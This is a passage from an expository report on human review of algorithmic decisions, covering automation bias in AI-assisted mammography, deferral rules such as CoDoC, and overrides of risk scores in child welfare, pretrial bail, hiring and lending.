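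In a later experiment, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026, *Automation bias in action*) had 10 readers from the NHS screening programme read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a real commercial AI system. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

When the AI wrongly flagged healthy women, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so false prompts did not increase false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three prompts, which had suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, although they had also seen the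 image before. Eye tracking showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This small drop is consistent with a less thorough search, but it probably doesn't explain most of the missed cancers.

The results also depend on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without false AI alarms and 23.3% with them, while the share did not change for very experienced readers. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes another mammography experiment, with 12 radiologists and 150 women. AI raised the radiologists' overall accuracy, and they spent more time on the areas that contained lesions.

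### Why both results can be true

MASAI measured the net effect of AI across its correct and incorrect outputs. Dratsch and Taib and their colleagues isolated the effect of its errors, using test sets with far more of them than a working programme would normally see.

In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 32 percentage points lower when they used the AI. If the AI misses 10% of all cancers, that drop lowers overall sensitivity by roughly 3.2 points. To offset it, the AI's marks must raise readers' sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points. In the test set, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. At that rate, the drop would lower overall sensitivity by 11.2 points, and the gain needed on the other cancers would be 17.2 points.

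A screening programme can therefore find more cancers overall while its readers get worse at catching the software's mistakes. This harms the women whose cancers the software misses, and if they come disproportionately from one group, the better average will not show that disparity. A programme that adopted AI because of MASAI would still need to measure how often its readers catch the software's mistakes.

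Another difference in design is that Dratsch and colleagues gave readers a complete verdict, whereas MASAI's readers first looked at the images without the marks, a mild form of cognitive forcing. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*) argues that the person reading beside the algorithm accounts for the difference between such findings. That is only part of the explanation, because the same person will do better or worse depending on how often the software is wrong and what it displays. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that over-reliance could grow as readers come to trust the system.

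### A rule for referring cases

MASAI varied the number of readers but always kept at least one, whereas deferral leaves some cases to the system alone. A simple rule for choosing those cases dates back to Chi-Keung Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should give no decision.

Suppose a classifier gives a case a probability p of belonging to the class "cancer". Suppose also that it is calibrated, so that 90% of the cases with a probability of 0.9 really are cancers. If the system decides alone, it chooses the likelier class, and its chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If it refers the case, the person is wrong with probability h, and the review costs k in salaries and delay. The designer has to express k in the same unit as errors. A cost of 2 points, or 0.02, means that the organisation would accept two more errors per 100 cases to save itself 100 reviews. The expected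 cost is lower with a referral when

min(p, 1 − p) > h + k.

The system should refer a case to a person when the classifier's estimated error exceeds the person's error plus a penalty for the review. If people are wrong in 8% of cases and the penalty is 2 percentage points, the threshold is 10%. Cases with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 then go to a person, and the system decides the others. At 0.7, the classifier has a 30% chance of being wrong, so referral is worthwhile. At 0.91, its 9% chance of error is slightly higher than the person's 8%, but the difference is smaller than the penalty, so the system decides. At 0.95, its chance of error is only 5%, so a review would add errors even if there were no penalty.

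The rule changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, which counts as 1. Suppose also that the expected harm from a human reading plus the cost of review is still 0.10. If p is the probability that a woman has cancer, the system may clear her by itself only if 20p is at most 0.10, so p must be 0.005 or less. It may still recall a woman by itself if p is 0.9 or above.

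A single average for human error can also mislead. The blurred images that confuse the classifier may be difficult for people too. If people are wrong on 35% of the cases to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.7, sending them those cases increases errors. A designer needs to know people's error rate on the cases the system would refer, which may be much higher than their overall rate.

### CoDoC, a rule learned from past readings

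CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) uses past cases to learn where clinicians do better than a diagnostic AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, from Google, DeepMind and other institutions, designed it to work with an existing AI that a hospital cannot modify (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.

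CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often clinicians report disease at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients. If the AI would classify a case as disease, deferring to clinicians helps when they would correctly clear enough healthy patients to outweigh the sick ones they would miss. Deferring also helps if the AI would classify a case as disease-free and clinicians would find enough sick patients to outweigh their false alarms. The designer sets the relative weight of missed disease and false alarms, and CoDoC defers at every score where deferring helps.

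The 12,169 British cases used to fit the deferral model included only 243 cancers. Many different cut-offs fit so few cancers equally well, and some would fail on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores before setting the cut-offs.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the system on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. With double reading for the deferred cases, it found 71.0% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading alone, without a meaningful loss of specificity. At another setting, it raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity and saved about 1.4 human readings per woman. In tuberculosis screening, the system improved on both clinicians and AI for three of five commercial AI products. For the other two, no rule based on the AI's confidence score could have significantly improved the results.

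For the deferred cases, these tests used readings that clinicians had made when they saw every patient. Radiologists who received only the deferred images might read them differently, because cancers would be more common and the deferral would suggest that the machine's classification was uncertain. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical".

Later work has not shown that plain deferral, in which a system chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reliably helps. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the diagnostic labels, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with AI on 92.3%. The best plain deferral system scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

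When Sun and colleagues added a third option, a radiologist with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to people. A version given only the disease being checked for did equally well. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a short table assigning each disease to a type of reader, without a model that analyzes each image. The result needs confirmation, though, because the dataset was small and the researchers had to pool the radiologists' readings into one imaginary expert.

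*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model defers uncertain diagnoses to the clinician, with reasons for and against each one. It says hospitals have been slow to adopt such tools because existing routines are hard to change and clinicians under time pressure don't want long exchanges with a machine.

### When uncertainty differs between groups

A rule that refers every case with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to a human can refer some groups more often than others, even though the thresholds are the same for everyone, because classifiers tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. If 10% of one group's cases and 30% of another's fall in that range, people in the second group wait for a human decision three times as often.

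Deferral can also widen a gap in errors between groups. In the table's invented example, each group has 1,000 cases, and the system refers 100 of them to people, who get 8% of those wrong.

| Errors per 1,000 cases | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Of these, in the 100 referred cases | 40 | 20 | |
| Of these, in the 900 cases it decides | 10 | 130 | |
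| After people review the referred cases | 18 | 138 | 120 |

Deferral helps both groups, but it helps group A more, because the classifier tends to have low confidence in the cases it gets wrong there. In group B it often has high confidence in wrong answers, so most of its errors are never referred to a person. Under the rule, no case that the system decides alone should have more than a 10% chance of error, yet the system gets 14.4% of those cases wrong in group B. The classifier's probabilities are therefore miscalibrated for that group, even if they look right for the population as a whole. If people also did worse on group B and got 25 of its 100 referred cases wrong, deferral would leave the group with 155 errors, more than the classifier would make alone.

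In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to handle uncertain cases under British law. With selective abstention, the system hides an uncertain prediction and the person decides unaided. With selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for a probability of 0.5. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 have an entropy above about 0.47.

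When a model abstains and leaves the decision to a loan officer, two applicants who are equally likely to repay may go through different processes because the training data included fewer people like one of them. That applicant may wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer handles the file. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think abstention would be hard to justify, since a lender could recalibrate the model, set thresholds by group or use friction instead.

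Friction keeps everyone in the same process and preserves whatever information the uncertain prediction contains. Its main danger is that a flag gives a prejudiced reviewer an excuse. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases where the prediction favours granting a loan, the flag appears, and the lender refuses. If that happens more often to one group, the warning harms the people it was meant to protect. They conclude that friction is legally preferable but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

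The evidence from mammography is a reason for caution about friction, which shows reviewers the predictions most likely to be wrong. In several experiments, readers followed wrong predictions even when they could have done better alone. Abstention avoids that influence by withholding the uncertain predictions. A designer who can measure how well reviewers do with and without those predictions should use the results to choose between friction and abstention, separately for each group.

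Whether referral is a burden also depends on what it leads to. A loan applicant sent to manual review may lose time, but a woman whose mammogram goes to a second radiologist is more likely to have any cancer found. In a programme like MASAI, the concern is therefore a group that the software refers too seldom.

### Requirements before the system decides who gets a reader

The provider should show that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated within each group by comparing the predicted share of positive cases with the actual share in every range of scores. British public bodies may have a legal duty to ask about this. Sargeant and colleagues cite a Court of Appeal ruling that South Wales Police breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its face-recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant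 and colleagues argue that a public body is unlikely to meet the duty if it buys a tool without asking the supplier about calibration by group.

When a condition is rare, the check needs data from many people. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, 10,000 women from one group provide only about 50 cancers, so a measured sensitivity of 80% could be wrong by 11 percentage points in either direction. Stored mammograms with known outcomes are the easiest way to get more cases.

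Once the system is running, the deployer also needs to check cases that the system decided alone. If people see only the referred cases, nobody will discover the 130 confident errors in group B. The system should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of its confident decisions, without marking which cases these are.

*Referral rates.* For each group, the deployer should record how many cases the system refers, how long people wait and how many final decisions are wrong. It should set limits on waiting times and provide enough reviewers to meet them. Forcing referral rates to be equal could do harm, because a group with more doubtful cases would get more unchecked machine decisions. The deployer should first find out whether the uncertainty comes from poor calibration or missing data, which the provider may be able to fix. Sargeant and colleagues also recommend logging the uncertainty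 of each prediction, whether it triggered a referral or a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

Finally, the deployer should test the whole workflow before relying on it, because past readings cannot show how people will behave when the software chooses their cases. MASAI is a good model because it had random assignment, real readers, a rule for stopping early and a follow-up long enough to count the cancers that everyone missed. A new trial could add a group in which readers don't see the scores or marks, to test whether showing them helps. It should report results for each group of women, including how many low-scoring cancers the single reader caught.

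A software update can change which women get a second reader, so approval should apply only to the version tested. The MASAI researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms so they could run the images through later versions. This would show whether an update scores cancers differently, but a new test would be needed to see how radiologists respond to the new scores.

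## Caseworkers and judges overriding risk scores

Officials who choose which families to investigate, or which defendants to release before trial, often never find out whether they were right, because their decision changes what happens next. In breast screening, a biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows whether the reader or the software was right. American child-welfare and pretrial agencies give officials a risk score and let them overrule it. Staff who did so at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania left a smaller gap between Black and white families than the score alone would have, but judges who did so in Kentucky widened a gap between Black and white defendants.

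### The score at the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year about children who may be in danger, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations. For the rest, mostly reports of neglect, a caseworker and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. A child may die if they wrongly decide not to send one, but an unnecessary investigation puts a family through a frightening intrusion.

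Since August 2016, these staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version contained two models. One estimated how likely a child was to be reported again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if it did. Both used county records such as earlier reports, jail and court histories, mental-health treatment and public benefits. The tool displayed the highest score for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. A foster-care score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could overrule it and document the reasons.

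Caseworkers gather information, assess the danger and recommend a decision before they run the tool and see the score. They then pass the file to the supervisor, who makes the final decision but has the score from the start. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

Neither model predicts abuse itself. Officials and courts decide whether a child enters foster care, so a model trained on their decisions also reproduces their habits.

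### A fault that produced wrong scores

For about the first year and a half, a fault in the tool's database queries returned zeros in place of nonzero values, so some displayed scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared staff decisions on reports with the same displayed score.

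When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. If they had followed the screen blindly, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Their suspicions were usually sound. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

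Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all reports marked as mandatory. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides.

These results are more encouraging than those of most experiments on automation bias, but the errors were unusually easy to catch. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, which staff could look up themselves. The study provides less evidence about whether staff notice when a correctly calculated score misjudges a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these staff had learned the job before the tool existed, so later recruits might do worse.

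Staff corrected individual cases but apparently did not discover the underlying fault, much as most physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that the AI had deteriorated. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the screen had listed the values behind each score. But staff might also have trusted that list and stopped checking the records.

### Black and white families

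*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with a policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. It found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the score alone, and was 9 points under staff who had the score. The county then supplied corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison.

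| Share of children investigated (corrected data) | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

After the correction, the researchers no longer claim that either the score alone or staff with the score was more accurate. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the score for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. Staff thought both outcomes were poor measures of abuse. Divorced parents may report each other out of spite, for example, and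 a teenager may enter care after a quarrel at home.

Researchers who watched the staff at work in 2021 found that staff often had information the model lacked, most importantly the allegation itself. One report scored 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home. Another scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and bad teeth. Staff also discounted old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research, quotes one who thought that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

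Many staff believed that the tool overestimated the risk of families who depend on public services, because county records include visits to county clinics but not to private therapists. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap. Some staff did so deliberately, while others said they paid no attention to race.

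The figures also support a less flattering explanation. Readers can calculate from the original data how often staff departed from each kind of recommendation.

| Staff overrides (original data) | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 or more, but staff did not investigate | 31% | 35% |
| Score below 15, but staff investigated | 45% | 40% |

In both rows, staff were slightly harsher towards Black children. The gap shrank because staff often disagreed with the score for everyone, and frequent overriding narrows a gap even when it is random. If staff had overridden scores at the same average rates for both groups, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5, further than it did. This doesn't prove that staff were prejudiced, since Black children's scores may have been higher within each row.

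Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, later examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether the tool changed the existing racial gap in staff decisions. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and its introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. The study compares periods before and after its launch, so other changes may have contributed. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

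In that study, disparity was lower when staff used the tool than when they decided alone, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it was lower than if the tool had decided alone. These findings can both be true. But Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the reduction they found to the rule that makes investigation the default for the highest scores. By making overrides harder, the county seems to have reduced a disparity that came from staff discretion.

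### A randomised trial in Colorado

Neither Allegheny comparison shows whether children were safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have the score available or hidden when staff decided whether to investigate. Teams of about five people heard the whole allegation read aloud, looked at the score if they wished and discussed the case until they agreed. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

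Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose score was available. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The effect seemed largest among the worst-harmed children, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not simply send investigators to the ones with high scores.

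The score predicted removal from the home, mainly from the family's past contact with child protection. Staff could already look up almost all of those records, but the model did not use the new allegation. The discussion notes suggest that a quick summary of the past left the teams more time to consider what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, though the trial did not test the score alone.

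Gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups were about half as large with the tool, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable rise in harm. Black children made up about 4% of the sample, so the trial is weak evidence about them.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey which found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Oregon has since stopped using its tool and California abandoned plans for one, both partly over fears about racial disparity. Allegheny has kept its tool and revised it several times. The present version predicts only foster-care placement and hides the numerical score when a family qualifies for the high-risk or low-risk default. A supervisor must still approve any decision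 to leave a high-risk report uninvestigated.

### Points for pretrial release

After an arrest, an American judge may release the defendant on a promise to return or require a deposit of money, known as cash bail. Many courts give the judge a points-based risk assessment, which is much simpler than a modern classifier. More than 40 counties use one called the Public Safety Assessment. Its designers used about 750,000 past cases to set whole-number weights for nine factors covering age and criminal history, so a clerk can add up the points by hand. In an invented example, a pending charge might count for one point and an earlier missed hearing for two, and three points might put the defendant at level 4 of 6.

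A machine-learning classifier may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody could follow on paper. The Allegheny tool falls between that and a points total, because it uses hundreds of inputs but, since 2018, has combined them with a fairly simple regression. A points total is easier to check, and a judge can see at once what it omits, such as the reason for a missed hearing. The total can still be wrong, and a fixed table then turns it into a recommendation that also reflects how much risk local officials will tolerate.

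In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed their randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the assessment in 948 cases and decided 943 others without it. The judge's decisions differed from the assessment's recommendations in 24.5% of the cases with the assessment and 30.1% of those without. In both groups, the judge required cash bail about a quarter of the time.

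The small increase in agreement did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. But the trial involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so it is weak evidence of how other judges use their discretion.

### Why nobody can simply count the mistakes

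The accuracy of a bail decision depends on what the defendant would have done if released without bail. The court finds this out only when the judge releases the person that way, because setting bail may change the person's behaviour, either through jail or through the money at stake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's choices determine which cases get a known answer.

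Random assignment offers a partial way round it. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants to each group, with these invented results.

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no trouble | 600 | 605 |
| Released, missed court or reoffended | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail, behaviour unknown | 250 | 240 |

Suppose N people in each group would have behaved well if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the score, the judge wrongly set bail for N − 600 people and wrongly released 150, which makes N − 450 errors. With the score, the judge made (N − 605) + 155 errors, which is also N − 450. The score therefore made no difference to the total number of errors.

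This method can't give an exact result for the score acting alone. In Dane County, when the judge decided without seeing the assessment, 89 people whom it recommended releasing had to post cash bail, and no one knows how they would have behaved if released unconditionally. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only the best and worst possible results, but the range was narrow enough to show that the recommendations were worse than the judge at predicting missed hearings and violent crime.

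The same problem limits any audit of overrides, because mistakes in lenient overrides are much easier to measure than mistakes in harsh ones. When the judge had the assessment, he or she released 162 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and the court could learn how each of them behaved. The judge also required bail from 70 people for whom the assessment recommended release, and the court could not learn how they would have behaved if released without bail.

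In child protection, a child whom the county does not investigate is less likely to enter foster care, because it is the county that removes children. Anyone who judges the decision whether to investigate by later removals is therefore partly measuring the effect of that decision. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not the county investigated the family.

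### Unequal overrides in Kentucky

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with a low or moderate risk level. Most judges were already using the risk levels, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the recommendation's effect from the prediction's. In cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by 30% to 40%.

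Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it, while a judge who ignored it takes the blame alone. Judges still overrode the recommendation often. According to a report from the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

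Albright found that, at the same risk level, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the research, add that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more closely. So the racial gap could grow even if each judge treated all defendants alike. No one checked how judges used or rejected the scores, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, and by 2016 more than half of the initial increase in releases had disappeared.

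Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews the evidence and concludes that risk-scoring tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Why discretion helped in one place and hurt in the other

The contrast comes partly from what the researchers measured. Following Allegheny's score would have meant investigating Black families far more often than white ones, so almost any pattern of frequent disagreement with the score would have narrowed that gap. In Kentucky, defendants at the same risk level all received the same recommendation, so there was no gap among them to narrow, and unequal overrides could only create one.

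The hotline staff also had better independent information than the judges. They had heard the allegation, could open the full records and could ask a colleague about a doubtful case. Bail hearings often last less than five minutes, according to TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), which describes Esthappan's interviews with judges. Much of what a judge can read in that time is criminal history, which the risk score already counts. But information can't be the whole explanation, because the Dane County judge did better than the recommendations.

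Judges and Allegheny's child-welfare staff also have different incentives. A judge who sets bail in one more case does not have to release somebody else. The Allegheny agency can investigate only as many reports as its staff can handle, and it investigated about 45% both before and after it adopted the tool. Investigating one family needlessly leaves less time for another, so staff have a reason to override high scores as well as low ones.

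Fear of a rare disaster affects both caseworkers and judges. A killing by a released defendant or the death of a child the county never visited may reach the newspapers, but a needless night in jail rarely does. The judges Esthappan interviewed were keenly aware of this, and often deferred to the score when they attributed a charge to poverty or addiction, since a mistake in such a case would do little damage to their reputations. If judges find some defendants more threatening because of race, the same fear would lead them to override scores unequally, though Albright's data cannot establish the motive.

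Hotline screeners in Allegheny get almost no feedback, so feedback does not explain the better results there. They don't learn what happened to the families they referred or left alone, except in some very rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Judges may hear about people they released who reoffended, but they never learn which of the people they detained could safely have been released. In both jobs, the mistakes that officials do hear about push them towards caution. These explanations remain partly conjecture, because researchers working from court and hotline records cannot vary one condition at a time, as they can in experiments with deliberately biased advice.

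### Requirements for a score that staff may overrule

The provider should list the information the score uses and, more usefully, the relevant information it leaves out. The deployer should give reviewers the omitted facts, the original records and enough time to read them. For a hotline, this means the full allegation and the result of the last visit. For a bail hearing, it means the circumstances of the arrest and the reasons for any missed court dates. The screen can include a field where reviewers note which of these facts affected their decision. If reviewers cite no omitted facts for most overrides, either they don't have independent information or they aren't using it.

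A designer can safely repeat the accidental test created by the fault in Allegheny's tool by having staff review closed cases, some with altered scores. The deployer would record how often staff corrected scores that were too high and scores that were too low. The test should include people hired after the tool was introduced.

A caseworker or judge who has read the file should be able to depart from the score without risking punishment for disagreement alone. If a released defendant later reoffends, the court should assess the decision by what the judge could have known at the time, whether or not the judge followed the score. Otherwise, following the score protects judges from blame, and they will follow it for that reason rather than because the evidence supports it.

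Accepting and rejecting a score should normally take equal effort, for example one sentence of reasons either way. In Allegheny, it takes more effort not to investigate a family scored as high-risk than to investigate it. Such an imbalance can be justified, and the county's default seems to have reduced both missed cases and racial disparity. But the designer should choose it deliberately, based on evidence about the harm of each kind of mistake, and check that reviewers aren't accepting scores just to avoid the extra work. Having a supervisor also examine a random sample of accepted scores would reduce the imbalance and allow overrides to be compared with acceptances.

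The deployer should audit overrides by group, separately for harsh and lenient ones, among cases with the same score. A broad band such as "15 or more" is too coarse, because one group may have more scores of 20 within it. The audit should compare offices as well as individual officials, since Kentucky's pattern came partly from differences between counties. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between override rates of 30% and 35%, an auditor needs nearly 1,400 cases from each group, more than most individual reviewers will handle in a year. Unequal rates do not prove discrimination by themselves, but they are a reason to read the files.

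To check whether overrides are correct, the agency needs an outcome that it records for everyone but does not control, such as hospital admissions. Where none exists, as with bail, it can randomly withhold the score in some cases and compare the two groups, as Dane County did. It should plan this before launch, because once every official has the score, no comparison group remains. The agency should also give reviewers regular summaries of what followed their decisions, including the cases they left alone, so that they don't hear only about a single disaster.

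## Recruiters and lenders given biased recommendations

When researchers deliberately biased hiring and lending recommendations, reviewers' choices shifted towards the bias. This happened even among professionals who often rejected the system's advice and knew it was biased. In field data from a Danish recruitment agency, recruiters did better but removed only part of the bias.

### A fair system and a discriminatory one

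*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they had just over 500 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. The same people received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much of the money to pay back.

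The researchers then trained two classifiers for each task to predict who would score in the top 30%. The generic classifier used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The fair classifier left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, to 84.5%. Both generic classifiers strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Income, which the fair classifiers still used, can carry some information about gender.

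Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's grades and a third saw the generic system's. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told people with the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to choose well.

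Participants followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, another term for under-reliance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

Even so, the systems changed whom participants chose. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans did not shrink. With the generic system, participants favoured men over women and Germans over Italians.

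Reviewers can reject the system's preferred candidate 45% of the time, often enough for an employer to think they judge independently, and still pass on its bias. If the preferred candidate were always a man, they would hire 55 men and 45 women from 100 mixed pairs. To counter the bias, reviewers would have to disagree more often when the system is unfair. These reviewers did not, even with a warning on the screen, which suggests that a notice may not be enough to meet a provider's Article 14 duties.

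Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. The influence was equally strong whether they had the fair system, the generic one or none. The researchers found no sign that prejudiced reviewers used fair grades as a baseline to discriminate more precisely, which they had worried might happen.

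The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Choosing between equally good résumés

Reviewers followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people from an online panel choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Names and club memberships indicated that two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any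 trial in which a participant chose him.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias. In the moderate conditions, it favoured white candidates as often as real language models had in a screening test, or favoured the other group to the same degree. In the severe conditions, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so one group always got two places. The table shows how often white candidates got two places for the high-status jobs.

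| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | People chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% |

Without AI, people treated the groups alike. With moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias closely, with no significant difference. They showed some resistance only to severe bias, which still swayed about nine choices in ten. A figure of 90.4% means that participants picked each white candidate about 95% of the time and each of the others about 55%. At 75%, those rates were 87.5% and 62.5%.

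Distrust of the AI offered limited protection against its bias. Among participants who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the probability of choosing more white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant largely ignored severely biased ones that fitted racial stereotypes, but followed equally biased ones that contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these participants recognised bias only when it matched a familiar stereotype.

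This experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so the recommendation broke the tie and nothing in the files contradicted it. Nobody had told participants that it might be biased. The professionals in the European experiment had been warned of possible bias, and they compared applicants who differed in several ways. Real shortlists contain both clear differences and near-ties, and a biased recommendation probably does most of its harm in the near-ties, where a reviewer can defend either choice.

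### A test of unconscious associations

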